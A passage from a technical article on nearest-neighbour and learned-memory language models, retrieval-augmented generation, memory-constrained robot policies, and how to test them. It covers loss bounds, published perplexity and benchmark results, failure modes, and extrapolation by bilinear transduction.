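| 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 1.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.65 | 1.05 | 2.86 | 0.28 |
| 0.80 | 1.61 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 3.00 | 20 | 0.04 |

If r is the memory's share, the mixture's total variation distance is at most r from the network's distribution and at most 1 − r from the memory's. A small share therefore keeps the output close to the network's distribution, but the output can still be far from the memory's.

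The bound still allows two kinds of harm. It covers only the token that actually comes next, so retrieval can raise a bad token's probability from 0 to 0.25, and sampling would then produce that token a quarter of the time. The permitted losses also multiply across tokens, so over 100 tokens at r = 0.25, the mixture could give a correct text a probability about 3 × 10⁻¹³ times as large as the network alone would.

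### The original results and where they came from

On WikiText-103, a benchmark of 103 million training tokens from Wikipedia, mixing in retrieved examples lowered test perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, a record in 2019. The store contained only the network's own training text. Khandelwal and colleagues also trained a network on 100 million tokens and gave it a store of 3 billion tokens. Its perplexity fell from 19.59 to 13.73, lower than the 15.17 of a network trained on all 3 billion.

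A store can also adapt a model to a new kind of text without training. A network trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books. Adding a store of books reduced this to 20.47, though a network trained on books reached 11.89. The best retrieval share for books was 0.65, compared with 0.25 on WikiText-103, as one would expect when the store covers the new text better than the network's training data does. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) reports that a store of legal text cut a news-trained network's perplexity on legal text from 106 to 12.

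It is not obvious why looking up the training data should help a network that has already trained on it. Neither better memorisation nor matching short word sequences explains the gain. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a second network until it predicted every training token perfectly, but mixing it with the first lowered perplexity on held-out text by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the store. Mixing in a model based on counts of short word sequences lowered it by only 0.2.

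The choice of hidden state mattered more. Keys from just before the network's last feedforward block gave a perplexity of 16.06, while keys from its final output gave 17.07. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that networks are better at recognising similar contexts than at predicting what follows them. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (Xu, Alon and Neubig, 2023) tested other distance functions, hidden states and ways of mixing.

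Much of the gain from retrieval on WikiText-103 came from stored passages that nearly copied the test text. In *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022) removed every stored passage that shared eight or more consecutive words with the test text. Retrieval then lowered perplexity from 18.65 to only 18.05, compared with 16.12 before the removal, so about three quarters of the improvement disappeared. Removing overlaps had a much smaller effect on a collection of books, which repeat each other less. Retrieval still lowered perplexity there from 50.95 to 44.97, compared with 43.93 before the removal. Measuring gains on text that overlaps with the store will therefore overestimate how much retrieval helps with new text.

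### Letting the share vary

Giving the memory a fixed share of every prediction is crude and wasteful. He and colleagues found that the memory gave the correct token a lower probability than the network did for 61 percent of tokens, so mixing made those predictions worse. Retrieval also slowed their model from 3,847 tokens a second to 277, and the memory took up 200 gigabytes.

He and colleagues trained a small network to predict how much weight the retrieved examples should get in each context. They fitted it on held-out text, because the store contains every training context and searching with one would return that same context. The network's inputs include the hidden state, the main network's confidence, and how often the last few words occur in the training data. They exclude distances to neighbours, because the network is used to decide whether to search at all. Skipping the half of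 the searches with the smallest predicted weights nearly doubled the speed and left perplexity almost unchanged (16.67 instead of 16.65).

Drozdov and colleagues varied the memory's share of the prediction according to how similar the context was to its nearest neighbour. They sorted contexts by this similarity, divided them into 32 equal groups, and tuned the share for each group, giving the memory more weight when the neighbour was close. Test perplexity fell from 16.12 to 15.50 on WikiText-103, but only from 43.93 to 43.58 on the books. After they removed the overlapping passages from the WikiText-103 store, varying the share lowered perplexity only from 18.05 to 18.03. Its main benefit on WikiText-103 therefore seems to have come from relying heavily on near-copies when they existed.

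An even simpler rule comes from machine translation. *Simple and Scalable Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (2023) sets the share to

r = max(0, 1 − d/τ)

where d is the distance to the nearest neighbour and τ is a fixed scale. At half that distance, memory and network have equal weight. Beyond τ the memory has none, and the output is exactly the network's. This resembles the weight e^(−λd) in distance-weighted mixing, except that it reaches zero at a finite distance.

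Other methods learn or derive the share. *kNN-Adapter* (2023) computes it from the neighbours and the network's probabilities, and one version gives each token in the vocabulary a different share. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) mixes predictions from similar contexts using weights motivated by bounds on the expected loss.

Letting the share vary weakens the guarantee on how much worse the mixture can do than the network alone. Drozdov and colleagues allowed shares of up to 0.95, at which a wrong retrieval can add 3 nats to the loss. The translation rule gives a share of 1 at a distance of 0, so r needs a cap there, just as w does in distance-weighted mixing. A cap of 0.9 would limit the increase to 2.3 nats. Whether a very close match should get a larger share than that depends on how often identical contexts in the store have different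 continuations.

### Better perplexity without better text

Lower perplexity did not lead to better writing in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023). Retrieval lowered a small GPT-2 model's perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text from 14.8 to 12.6. The model continued 5,000 passages by 150 tokens each. With retrieval, the continuations scored slightly higher on an automatic measure of similarity to human writing, at 0.793 instead of 0.773. But retrieval also raised their perplexity under GPT-3, a larger model, from 13.1 to 14.8, and did not improve the overlap between the names in them and those in the real continuations.

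Three professional editors then compared 45 pairs of continuations. They preferred the text written without retrieval 51 percent of the time, and all three agreed on only 17 pairs. This test can rule out a large improvement from retrieval, but it is too small to rule out a modest one.

The loss bound helps explain how perplexity can improve while most predictions get worse. At r = 0.25, a useless retrieval raises the loss on a token by at most 0.29 nats, but a good one can lower it by far more. In one of Khandelwal and colleagues' examples, the network gave the correct word a probability of 0.025, and the memory gave it 0.995 because the store held a nearly identical sentence. The mixture gives it 0.27, which lowers the loss by 2.4 nats, enough to offset at least eight useless retrievals. Only 42 percent of tokens improved in the generation study, yet the average loss fell. When a program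 writes its own text, a few large gains on particular words may matter less than slightly worse choices at most of the others.

The second explanation resembles compounding error in robots. During generation, the model searches the store using text it has written, which may be unlike anything stored there. The study found that as the text grew longer, the memory's distribution became more spread out faster than the network's did. Perplexity on human text doesn't capture this effect, much as a driving policy's prediction error on an expert's recordings doesn't capture how its errors compound.

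Retrieval doesn't improve reasoning either. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) added stores of retrievable text to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A general store held Wikipedia text, news and reviews, and the other held mathematics textbooks. Each store lowered perplexity on its own kind of text and raised it on the other kind. The general store raised perplexity on textbooks by 11 to 14 percent.

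On six sets of questions that need factual knowledge and some reasoning, the model with retrieval scored lower in 35 of 36 comparisons. But 28 of the 36 differences were under one percentage point, so retrieval gave no benefit and probably lowered scores slightly. On arithmetic word problems, Llama 2 had the largest drop, from 14.8 percent to 12.1 percent with the general store and to 13.5 percent with the textbooks.

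Geng and colleagues describe a question about an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and guest-starred in *Twin Peaks*. Retrieval found actors from *Stargate SG-1* but did not combine the two facts. Each retrieved neighbour adds weight to a next token based on its own context, and summing those weights can't connect facts from different contexts.

They also tested the case where the correct answer is always among the neighbours. Llama 3's accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, rose from 25 to only 50 percent. The fixed share given to the neighbours may be part of why accuracy rose no further. It was at most 0.3, and at that value even unanimous neighbours can't change the network's choice if its probability exceeds the right token's by more than 0.43. The perplexity of the answers fell from 158 to 8 in the same test, which again shows that perplexity can improve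 greatly while many answers remain wrong.

Khandelwal and colleagues found the method most helpful for rare patterns such as names and facts. *kNNProxy* (2026) reports later evidence that the gains concentrate on frequent tokens, and that rare tokens benefit little even when the store contains many of them. Both findings can be true, because a rare phrase often consists of common tokens.

### Learned memories

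A store of several hundred gigabytes is expensive to search for every token. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Decoder*, replace it with a second language model trained to imitate the memory's distribution. They run retrieval once for every position in the training text, excluding the position itself, and save the results. The second model, with output distribution q, then learns to minimise

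β·KL(p_mem ‖ q) + (1 − β)·(−ln q(y))

The first term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum of p_mem·ln(p_mem/q) over all tokens and measures how badly q reproduces the retrieved distribution. The second term is the ordinary loss on the actual next token y. Cao and colleagues set β to 0.5. At run time, both models process the same context, and the program mixes their outputs in a fixed proportion.

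The next table gives perplexity on WikiText-103 for two GPT-2 models that had trained on other text.

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 24.89 | 14.39 |
| Retrieved text in the prompt | 18.46 | 11.21 |
| Nearest-neighbour language model | 15.62 | 11.30 |
| Memory Decoder | 13.36 | 10.93 |
| Further training of the whole model | 14.76 | 10.16 |

The comparison with the nearest-neighbour model favours Memory Decoder because of how Cao and colleagues set it up. They tuned Memory Decoder's share of the prediction for each model, between 0.55 and 0.80, but kept the nearest-neighbour model's share at 0.25, although a higher share had worked better for adaptation in 2019. Memory Decoder's speed advantage is clearer: in one test it took 1.28 times as long as the base model, while the nearest-neighbour model took 2.17 times as long.

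The network's performance depends on its training target. When mixed with GPT-2 small, a network trained only to predict the text gave a perplexity of 15.95, compared with 13.36 for the network of the same size that also learned to imitate retrieval. So a trained network can replace the store if it learns from the retrieved distributions instead of memorising the text. *MLP Memory* (2025) trains a network for the same purpose, using the main model's hidden state as input.

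Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, built a store of 207 billion tokens and trained memory models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to imitate it. Adding the largest memory to Pythia-410M raised its average score on 17 benchmarks from 29.86 to 37.34, slightly above the 37.24 of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. But the memory holds most of the combined system's parameters, and it started as a copy of Pythia-6.9B before training on another 300 billion tokens. Pythia-6.9B scores 36.30 alone, so the fairer measure of the gain is about one point.

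When the memory and the main model were the same size, scores improved in 47 of 51 comparisons, by about 1.5 points on average. HotpotQA scores improved at all three sizes, unlike in Geng and colleagues' tests of real retrieval. Learned memories may avoid some of the damage from real retrieval because they are also trained on the actual next token, but the two studies used different models and scoring rules.

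#### Does a learned memory keep any tie to the examples?

A nearest-neighbour model's memory gives a probability of 0 to any token that doesn't appear in the neighbours. Cao and colleagues report that usually only two or three of about 50,000 tokens get a nonzero probability. A learned memory gives every token some probability. Developers can also list the entries behind a nearest-neighbour prediction and delete a bad one, which they can't do with a learned memory because it has no entries.

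The training loss doesn't restore the tie to the retrieved examples. In the direction Cao and colleagues use, a token that retrieval excludes adds nothing to the divergence because its p_mem is 0, although they write that the divergence heavily penalises probability on such tokens. If retrieval gives all its weight to one token and q gives that token 0.9, the divergence is 0.105 wherever the remaining 0.1 goes, because it depends only on the probability q gives the retrieved token.

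The learned memory's predictions can differ from those of retrieval. For the name "Jacobi" at the end of a list of actors, retrieval gave a probability of 9 percent and Memory Decoder gave 69 percent. The difference was an improvement in this case, but the method does not guarantee that other differences will be improvements.

Wei and colleagues compared the memory's predictions with retrieval's on 1,024 contexts from a biology store. The most probable token was the same in 87 percent of cases, and making the two distributions equal would have required moving 8 percent of the probability on average. These contexts came from the memory's own training data, so the test doesn't measure agreement in unfamiliar contexts, where a constraint matters most.

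The loss bound relative to the main model still holds, because it applies to any second distribution, including one from a badly trained network. But Memory Decoder's larger shares make the bound loose. With a memory share of 0.80, the mixture can add 1.61 nats to the loss and reduce a token's probability from 0.8 under the main model to 0.16, even when that token was right. In effect, Memory Decoder replaces a constraint based on examples with a mixture of two networks, both of which extrapolate.

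### Retrieved text in the prompt

The more common way to use retrieval is to place the retrieved passages in the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The network then processes the passages together with the question and computes a single distribution over the next token. No formula limits how much the passages can change this distribution, or requires the distribution to agree with them. One misleading sentence could reduce a token's probability from 0.8 to almost zero, and the network could also ignore a correct passage.

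Wei and colleagues used this method as a baseline, retrieving five documents per question, and its effects varied widely. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on legal tasks rose from 32.7 to 40.7, while OLMo-2-7B's score on financial tasks fell from 48.4 to 40.9. Retrieval raised the average score across biology, law and finance for five of the seven models and lowered it for the other two, including the smallest.

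Larger models may make better use of retrieved text. In Cao and colleagues' WikiText-103 comparison, putting the text in the prompt was clearly worse than nearest-neighbour mixing for GPT-2 small but slightly better for GPT-2 XL. Large robot models also benefit from retrieved examples in their input. Putting passages in the prompt lets a network relate them to each other, which nearest-neighbour mixing can't do because it only adds up votes for the next token. This is a good reason to prefer the prompt for questions that need several facts.

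A builder can keep the flexibility of putting retrieved passages in the prompt and still limit how much they worsen predictions. To do this, the builder runs the model twice, with and without the passages, and averages the two distributions, with a fixed weight r on the one that uses the passages. Whatever the passages contain, the loss on any token is then at most −ln(1 − r) higher than it would be without them. This doubles the number of model runs. It also ties the output to the predictions made without the passages, so it only helps if the builder trusts those predictions more.

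## Testing a constrained model and recognising its failures

The formulas in the earlier sections limit what a constrained model can output, but only tests can show whether the model makes smaller errors than simpler alternatives, and at which distances from its memories.

### Which comparisons to run

A memory-consistent network differs from an ordinary one in having an output limit L, a codebook, a rule for choosing the memories and a weight that depends on distance. If it performs better, any of these could be the reason, so a tester needs several comparisons.

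| Compare the full model with | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| The network alone, with no output limit | The combined effect of the limit and the memories |
| The network with only the output limit | The effect of the memories |
| Nearest-neighbour prediction from the same codebook | What the network adds |
| The same model with randomly chosen memories | Whether the choice of memories matters |
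| A network that receives the neighbours as input, without mixing | Whether the formula matters, or only the information in the neighbours |

The published experiments cover parts of this table. In the 2023 comparison by Sridhar and colleagues, the ordinary network had a tanh, apparently at its output. That would keep its actions between −1 and 1 and make it the limit-only version, so the large gain on the pen task with human demonstrations probably comes from the memories rather than the limit. Their nearest-neighbour baseline searched all the training data, whereas the full model stored only a tenth of it as memories. Beating that baseline is a stronger result than beating a lookup in the same memories, but it doesn't measure the network's contribution, because the two systems also differ in how much data they can search.

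Random memories usually leave larger gaps, so the distance d grows and the memory weight w falls. The model may then do worse because it relies less on its memories, even if each memory is as useful as before. Adjusting the decay rate λ until both versions have the same median w removes this confound. Testing several random codebooks also helps, since a single draw may happen to be good or bad. A harsher control keeps w unchanged but takes the action from a random memory. If the policy still does well, the content of the memories hardly matters.

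For the last comparison, the tester adds the neighbours to the network's input and trains one version with mixing and one without. Published results differ on how much the mixing matters, so a builder shouldn't assume how much it will matter in a new system. Training each version several times shows how much the results vary by chance.

Starting all versions from the same scenes makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the full model succeeds in 60 of 100 scenes and the limit-only network in 48. If the two ran on different scenes, a difference this large would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. When they share scenes, the comparison depends only on the scenes where one version succeeded and the other failed. If 18 of these favour the full model and 6 favour the limit-only network, the exact paired test gives a probability of about 2 percent. The test still treats the scenes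 as independent, so a tester with several scenes per task should also resample whole tasks.

### Measuring error at each distance

Success rates don't show where a constraint helps. For that, the tester has to relate the error to the distance from the nearest memory:

1. Hold out whole demonstrations, and keep all their states out of the codebook.
2. For each held-out state, record d, w, the model's output and the expert's action.
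3. Run the policy and record the same quantities at every step. Ask the expert for the right action in a sample of these on-policy states, with extra samples at large distances.
4. Sort the held-out states by d and divide them into ten equal groups. Use the same boundaries for the on-policy states, and put any state beyond the largest held-out distance in an eleventh group.
5. Plot the average error, the 95th percentile of the error and the median w for each group.
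6. Do the same for the comparison models, always using distances to the full model's codebook.

The third step is easy in a simulator with a scripted expert. On a real robot, a person may have to label a few hundred camera images. Even without labels, the plot of d and w over time shows whether d rises before a run fails.

The following table uses invented numbers, with λ = 0.5, to show why the average is not enough.

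| Held-out states (invented data) | Median d | w | Error, network with limit only | Error, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest half | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Next 40 percent | 1.5 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Farthest tenth | 6 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| All states | | | 0.174 | 0.134 |

The memories lower the average error by 23 percent but don't reduce it for the farthest tenth of states, where the network supplies 95 percent of the output. A tester who saw only the last row might conclude that the constraint had fixed the network's behaviour far from the data, although all the improvement came from states near the memories.

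The overall gain also depends on which states the policy visits. Suppose the errors at each distance stay the same, but 40 percent of on-policy states fall in the farthest group, 40 percent in the middle one and 20 percent in the nearest. The average errors are then 0.324 and 0.302, and the improvement shrinks to 7 percent.

The error at a given distance may differ between recorded and on-policy states. If the error at d = 1 is 0.08 on recorded states and 0.30 on on-policy states, the distance measure leaves out something that matters for the action.

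The tester can also check the code against the formula. The output may differ from the stored action a by at most (1 − w)(L + |a|), so the ratio of the actual difference to this limit should never exceed 1. The check should find the nearest memory with a fresh search of the whole codebook. A ratio above 1 then shows that the program used the wrong memory, for example because a search shortcut missed the nearest one. Ratios that are often close to 1 suggest that the constraint is limiting the network's output, so λ may be too small or an important memory may be missing.

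### Failures and their signs

#### Large errors close to a memory

One cause is a near neighbour that serves a different goal, as when retrieval confuses putting a bowl in a drawer with putting it on top of the cabinet. Most errors at small distances will then be close to zero, but a few will be very large. The builder can test for this directly by keeping the scene fixed and changing only the goal or the written instruction. If d stays small and the retrieved action stays the same, the distance does not include the goal, and the builder has to add it or search only demonstrations with the right goal.

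A wrong stored example produces similar errors. At the memory itself w is 1, so the model reproduces the wrong action exactly, and no amount of training changes that. If an operator's slip entered both the training data and the codebook, the training error won't reveal it, because the model's output matches the recorded action. To find such entries, a builder can predict each memory's action from its nearest neighbours in other demonstrations and flag the entries where the predicted and stored actions differ most. Some will be correct but unusual, such as a rare recovery from a skid, so a person should check them before deleting any.

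Stored examples can also become outdated. Suppose a robot gets a gripper with longer fingers, and every stored closing command is now too high by 0.2. A network retrained on new recordings could learn the right command, but at w = 0.9 the old memory would still add an error of 0.18. To cancel that error, the network would have to output a command 1.8 too low, which is usually outside its limit. When memories are outdated in this way, the error at small distances rises after the equipment change, while the distances stay the same. A builder can replace the affected memories immediately, but should then retrain the network.

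#### Two valid actions that average to an invalid one

Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead, and the robot can pass it on the left (−1) or on the right (+1). The nearest memory says −1, the network says +1 and w is 0.5. The mixed output is

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (+1) = 0

and the robot drives into the obstacle. The problem isn't confined to w = 0.5. The mixture is 1 − 2w, so if the robot needs to steer by at least 0.6 in either direction to avoid the obstacle, every w between 0.2 and 0.8 causes a collision. For λ = 0.5, that means every distance between about 0.45 and 3.2.

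Training with the mixture doesn't reliably prevent this. If the expert went right in a state with w = 0.5 and a memory of −1, the network would have to return 3 to correct the output, which a limit of L = 1 doesn't allow. If the demonstrations in similar states go left and right equally often, an output of 0 minimises the squared error even without that limit. An ordinary network also has the second problem, but a nearest-neighbour policy has neither.

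The method can still work when demonstrations contain several valid actions. In the pen task, Sridhar and colleagues note that some people kept their little finger above the pen throughout and others kept it below. The memory-consistent network still had a much higher return than a diffusion policy, even though diffusion policies are better suited to such data. They attribute its advantage to smaller compounding errors. Averaging is probably most harmful where an action between the valid ones is physically impossible or dangerous.

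A tester can detect errors caused by averaging by comparing the stored action, the network's output and their mixture in each state. If the stored action and the network's output are each close to an action the expert took in similar states, but the mixture is not close to any such action, the averaging created the error. These cases should occur mostly at intermediate values of the mixing weight w.

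One remedy is to switch between the two actions instead of averaging them, using the stored action when w is above 0.5 and the network's when it is below. This never produces an in-between action, but the output can jump at the switching distance. Another remedy is to retrieve several memories and mix the network's output with the stored action most similar to it. The bound then applies to that action's memory, which may be farther away and so have a smaller w.

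#### Sudden changes between similar states

The output of a distance-weighted mixture jumps when the nearest memory changes. On a robot this can look like twitching, especially when the state stays near the boundary between two memories and the nearest one keeps alternating. Sensor noise or a badly trained network can also cause twitching. To find the cause, a tester can record which memory the model used at each step. If the action typically changes by 0.02 while the memory stays the same and by 0.15 when it switches, the switching is causing the twitching.

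Keeping the current memory until another is at least, say, 10 percent closer stops the model from switching rapidly between memories. The jump still happens, but less often, and the model sometimes uses a memory that isn't quite the nearest.

#### Small distances on unfamiliar inputs

The most dangerous failure occurs when an unfamiliar input lands close to a memory. The model then repeats the stored action with a high w, and every signal a builder might monitor looks normal. For example, a glass door in the robot's path may barely change the features that an image network computes.

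Ordinary recordings can't be used to check whether the distance detects unfamiliar inputs, because they don't contain any. The tester has to create some by changing one relevant thing at a time, such as removing the object, swapping the tool or moving an obstacle into the path. If 95 percent of held-out states lie within 4.5 of a memory, most of the altered states should lie more than 4.5 from every memory. The tester should also make changes that don't matter for the action, such as dimming the lights or replacing the tablecloth, and check that the distance stays almost the same. If the distance changes with the tablecloth but not with the obstacle, it is unsuitable, even if the model's average error is low.

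These tests cover only changes somebody thought of. An independent check, such as a force sensor that stops the arm on unexpected contact, is therefore valuable even when the distance passes every test.

### What the constraint costs in generalisation

A constrained model can pass every test above and still give a worse answer than a simple unconstrained one. Suppose a model learns y = 2x from examples with x between 0 and 1, including one at x = 1, and then receives x = 3.

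| Method | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 2 |
| Gaussian process with mean 0 and a stationary kernel that decays with distance | Tends to 0 |
| Distance-weighted mixing, λ = 0.5 and L = 2 | Between −0.53 and 2 |
| Linear model | 6 |

(A stationary kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs. How close the Gaussian process gets to 0 at x = 3 depends on how fast its kernel decays.)

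Only the linear model gives the correct value, 6. The mixed model can't reach 6 with any network weights unless L is at least 8.3. Raising L that far also loosens the constraint close to the data. At x = 1.1, the permitted range would widen from 1.80–2.00 to 1.50–2.31.

But the linear model is correct only because the function continues as a straight line. If y rises to 2 at x = 1 and then stays there, as flow does once a valve is fully open, nearest neighbour is correct and the linear model is off by 4. If y falls back to 0, the Gaussian process is correct. The examples between 0 and 1 are identical in all three cases.

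#### Why the training data can't settle the choice

Aguilar and colleagues state this in general form. For any limited training range, infinitely many processes agree within it to any chosen tolerance and differ arbitrarily outside it. They also calculate how well any procedure could tell two such processes apart. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the processes on the training inputs, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and n the number of examples. In the less favourable of the two cases, the probability of identifying the right process is at most

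Φ(√n·ε/(2σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ε = 0.01, σ = 0.2 and n = 100, this is 60 percent, hardly better than a coin toss. With 10,000 examples, it rises to 99 percent. But if the processes agree exactly on the training range, as the straight line and the valve do, ε is 0 and the probability stays at 50 percent however many examples there are. Cross-validation and held-out error are covered by the same limit if they use only data from that range.

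In their experiments, the assumption decides the outcome. Between −π and π, sin(x) and a ninth-degree polynomial differ by at most about 1.1 percent. Given raw x, SINDy, a method that searches for a short equation, fitted noise-free examples of either function with no measurable error. Between π and 3π, its error was zero for the polynomial but more than 9,999 percent for the sine.

TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, had the opposite bias. It continued the sine with an error of 8.9 percent, but it also continued the polynomial examples as a sine, with an error of 99.8 percent. This bias came from pretraining on large amounts of data, and the examples could not correct it.

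A builder who ties outputs to memories also assumes that the right answer far from the data resembles a stored one or a default. Making this assumption can be sensible even when it is probably false. In the example, an output of 2 where 6 is right may be harmless, while an output of 6 where 2 is right may burst a pipe. The builder then has reason to use the constraint because of the harm each error could do, not because of evidence about the function.

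A few examples just outside the training range can help far more than many inside it. At a distance u beyond x = 1, the straight line and the valve differ by 2u. According to a second formula from Aguilar and colleagues, ten measurements spread evenly between 1 and 1.1, with noise of 0.1, identify the right one with a probability of about 97 percent. For a robot, this might mean recording demonstrations that start slightly outside the usual positions. But the measurements can't rule out a valve that is fully open at x = 1.2, so they support predictions only slightly beyond x = 1.1.

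### Using stored examples to extrapolate

Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, use stored examples for the opposite purpose. Their method, bilinear transduction, picks a training input x′ as an anchor and predicts the output for a new input x from the anchor and the difference between the two:

h(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x − x′)·gⱼ(x′)

Here f and g are neural networks that each return a list of p numbers. During training, the method pairs training examples and learns to predict the output of one from its difference from the other. For a new input x, it picks an anchor whose difference from x is close to a difference between two training inputs. The anchor and the difference are then both similar to ones used in training, even if they never occurred together.

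For y = 2x, the networks could learn f(x − x′) = (2(x − x′), 1) and g(x′) = (1, 2x′), whose dot product is 2x. Suppose the training inputs again lie between 0 and 1 and the query is x = 1.8. An anchor at 0.9 leaves a difference of 0.9, which also occurs in training, for example between 0.95 and 0.05. The method can therefore return 3.6, though no training output exceeded 2. At x = 3, every anchor leaves a difference of at least 2, but the largest difference in training is 1, so the method guarantees nothing there. In a test on a one-dimensional function, Netanyahu and colleagues found that predictions were accurate outside the training range up to a distance about equal to its width.

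#### What the method assumes

The idea resembles filling in a table whose rows are differences, whose columns are anchors and whose entries are outputs. If every row is a multiple of every other, the table has rank 1, and three entries in a two-by-two block determine the fourth. For example, if the first row is 2 and 4 and the second row starts with 3, the missing entry is 6. The table for y = 2x has rank 2, so filling it in takes more known entries.

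The guarantee depends on three assumptions. First, the training data must contain the anchors and the differences in enough combinations to fill all but one block of the table. Second, the true function must have the form above, with lists of length p. Third, the known part of the table must vary in all p directions, since otherwise it can't determine the rest. Subtracting one input from another must also give a meaningful result, which is true of positions and masses but not of raw images.

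If these assumptions hold and the training error is small enough, the mean squared error on the new inputs is at most κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴) times the training error. Better coverage makes κ smaller, M limits the size of the true outputs, and σ (here unrelated to noise) measures how far the third assumption holds. With κ = 3, the lowest value the coverage assumption allows, and M = σ, the multiplier is 585, so a training error of 0.0001 guarantees an error of at most about 0.06 on the new inputs. Unlike the cones, this guarantee depends on both the training and the true function. The method doesn't use the anchor's stored output at prediction time, so its prediction isn't constrained to stay close to that output either.

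#### Results

Bilinear transduction extrapolated periodic functions well, including one whose waves grew in height, but did much worse on a polynomial. Netanyahu and colleagues also tested it on predicting where to grasp objects and on controlling simulated robots. In the pushing task, for example, the training goals were all on one side of the table and the test goals on the other. The results table gives average errors on inputs outside the training range. Its fourth column is for a network that received the anchor and the difference but didn't have to combine them in the bilinear form.

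| Task | Linear model | Ordinary network | Anchor and difference, ordinary network | Bilinear transduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping a mug | 0.068 | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.013 |
| Reaching a goal | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Pushing an object | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.020 |
| Striking balls of new masses | 0.609 | 0.469 | 0.495 | 0.149 |
| Moving a ball with a robot hand | 0.337 | 0.331 | 0.409 | 0.147 |

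The pushing result is the most convincing. An anchor alone reduced the error by little more than a third, and the bilinear form accounts for the rest of the improvement. On the reaching task, a linear model did equally well, so one is always worth trying first.

The gains also depend on how the designer represents the inputs. When Netanyahu and colleagues added periodic features, the ordinary network's error in the ball-striking task fell to 0.151, level with bilinear transduction's. In the robot-hand task, the same features raised bilinear transduction's error to 0.365.

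The choice of training pairs can also matter. For a grasping model trained on mugs, bottles and teapots together, the error was 0.068 when pairs could mix different kinds of object and 0.027 when both objects in a pair had to be the same kind. Mixing presumably hurts because the difference between a mug and a teapot follows no simple rule that carries over to other pairs. A version that learned which pairs to use, using some object labels, had an error of 0.024.

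#### Later work

Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to materials and molecules in *Known Unknowns*. They held out the 5 percent of samples with the highest value of a property and trained on the rest, since people searching for new materials usually want extreme values. To predict the stiffness of the compound B₄ReU, the model used BiHoPd as its anchor, although the training data contained the very similar B₄ReTh, which a nearest-neighbour method would probably have used. The method selects an anchor whose difference from the new compound resembles a difference between two training compounds. Here, the step from BiHoPd to B₄ReU closely resembled the step from BiDyPd to B₄ReTh.

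On one materials dataset, the average error for bulk modulus (resistance to compression) was 47.4 gigapascals, compared with 59.3 for the best other method. The errors for band gap and thermal expansion, however, were slightly higher than the best competitor's. For the energy needed to dissolve a molecule in water, the error fell from 0.42 to 0.08. The theory fits this use less well, because it concerns inputs outside the training range, while here the outputs were outside it.

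*Compositional Conservatism* (2024) applies the method to offline reinforcement learning and interprets it as a special case of compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. In *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, Ousherovitch and Wang (2026) extend the method from single inputs to whole tasks. Their model can predict a projectile's path under a gravity of 25 from a known path under a gravity of 20 and a shift of 5. They report large improvements over existing methods but stress that the approach suits only tasks related by a transformation that also appears in the training data.

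#### Choosing between extrapolation and a bound

Bilinear transduction is the better choice when a builder has reason to believe that equal differences have related effects across the whole range, and when queries lie within about one data width of the training inputs. It also helps if somebody checks the predictions before acting on them. A laboratory that screens thousands of compounds will test the most promising ones anyway, so a wrong prediction wastes one experiment, whereas a model that never predicts a value above the training range can't identify a record-breaking material.

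A bound is preferable when the output takes effect immediately and a large error would be harmful, as in most robot control, or when nobody can predict how future inputs will differ from the training data. The bound has to remain tight at the distances that matter, so distance-weighted mixing is unsuitable if λ makes w almost zero there.

Before choosing a model, a builder can hold out the outermost fifth of the training range, train every candidate on the rest and compare their errors on the held-out part. If bilinear transduction or a linear model does much better than the memory-based models, the function probably continues in a regular way through the held-out part, though the test can't show that it does so beyond the recorded data.

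A controller can also combine the two approaches, using bilinear transduction when an anchor with a familiar difference exists and a bounded fallback when none does. Clipping the prediction to the range of safe commands protects against the remaining errors. In the example of y = 2x, this controller would extrapolate up to x = 2 and use the fallback at x = 3.
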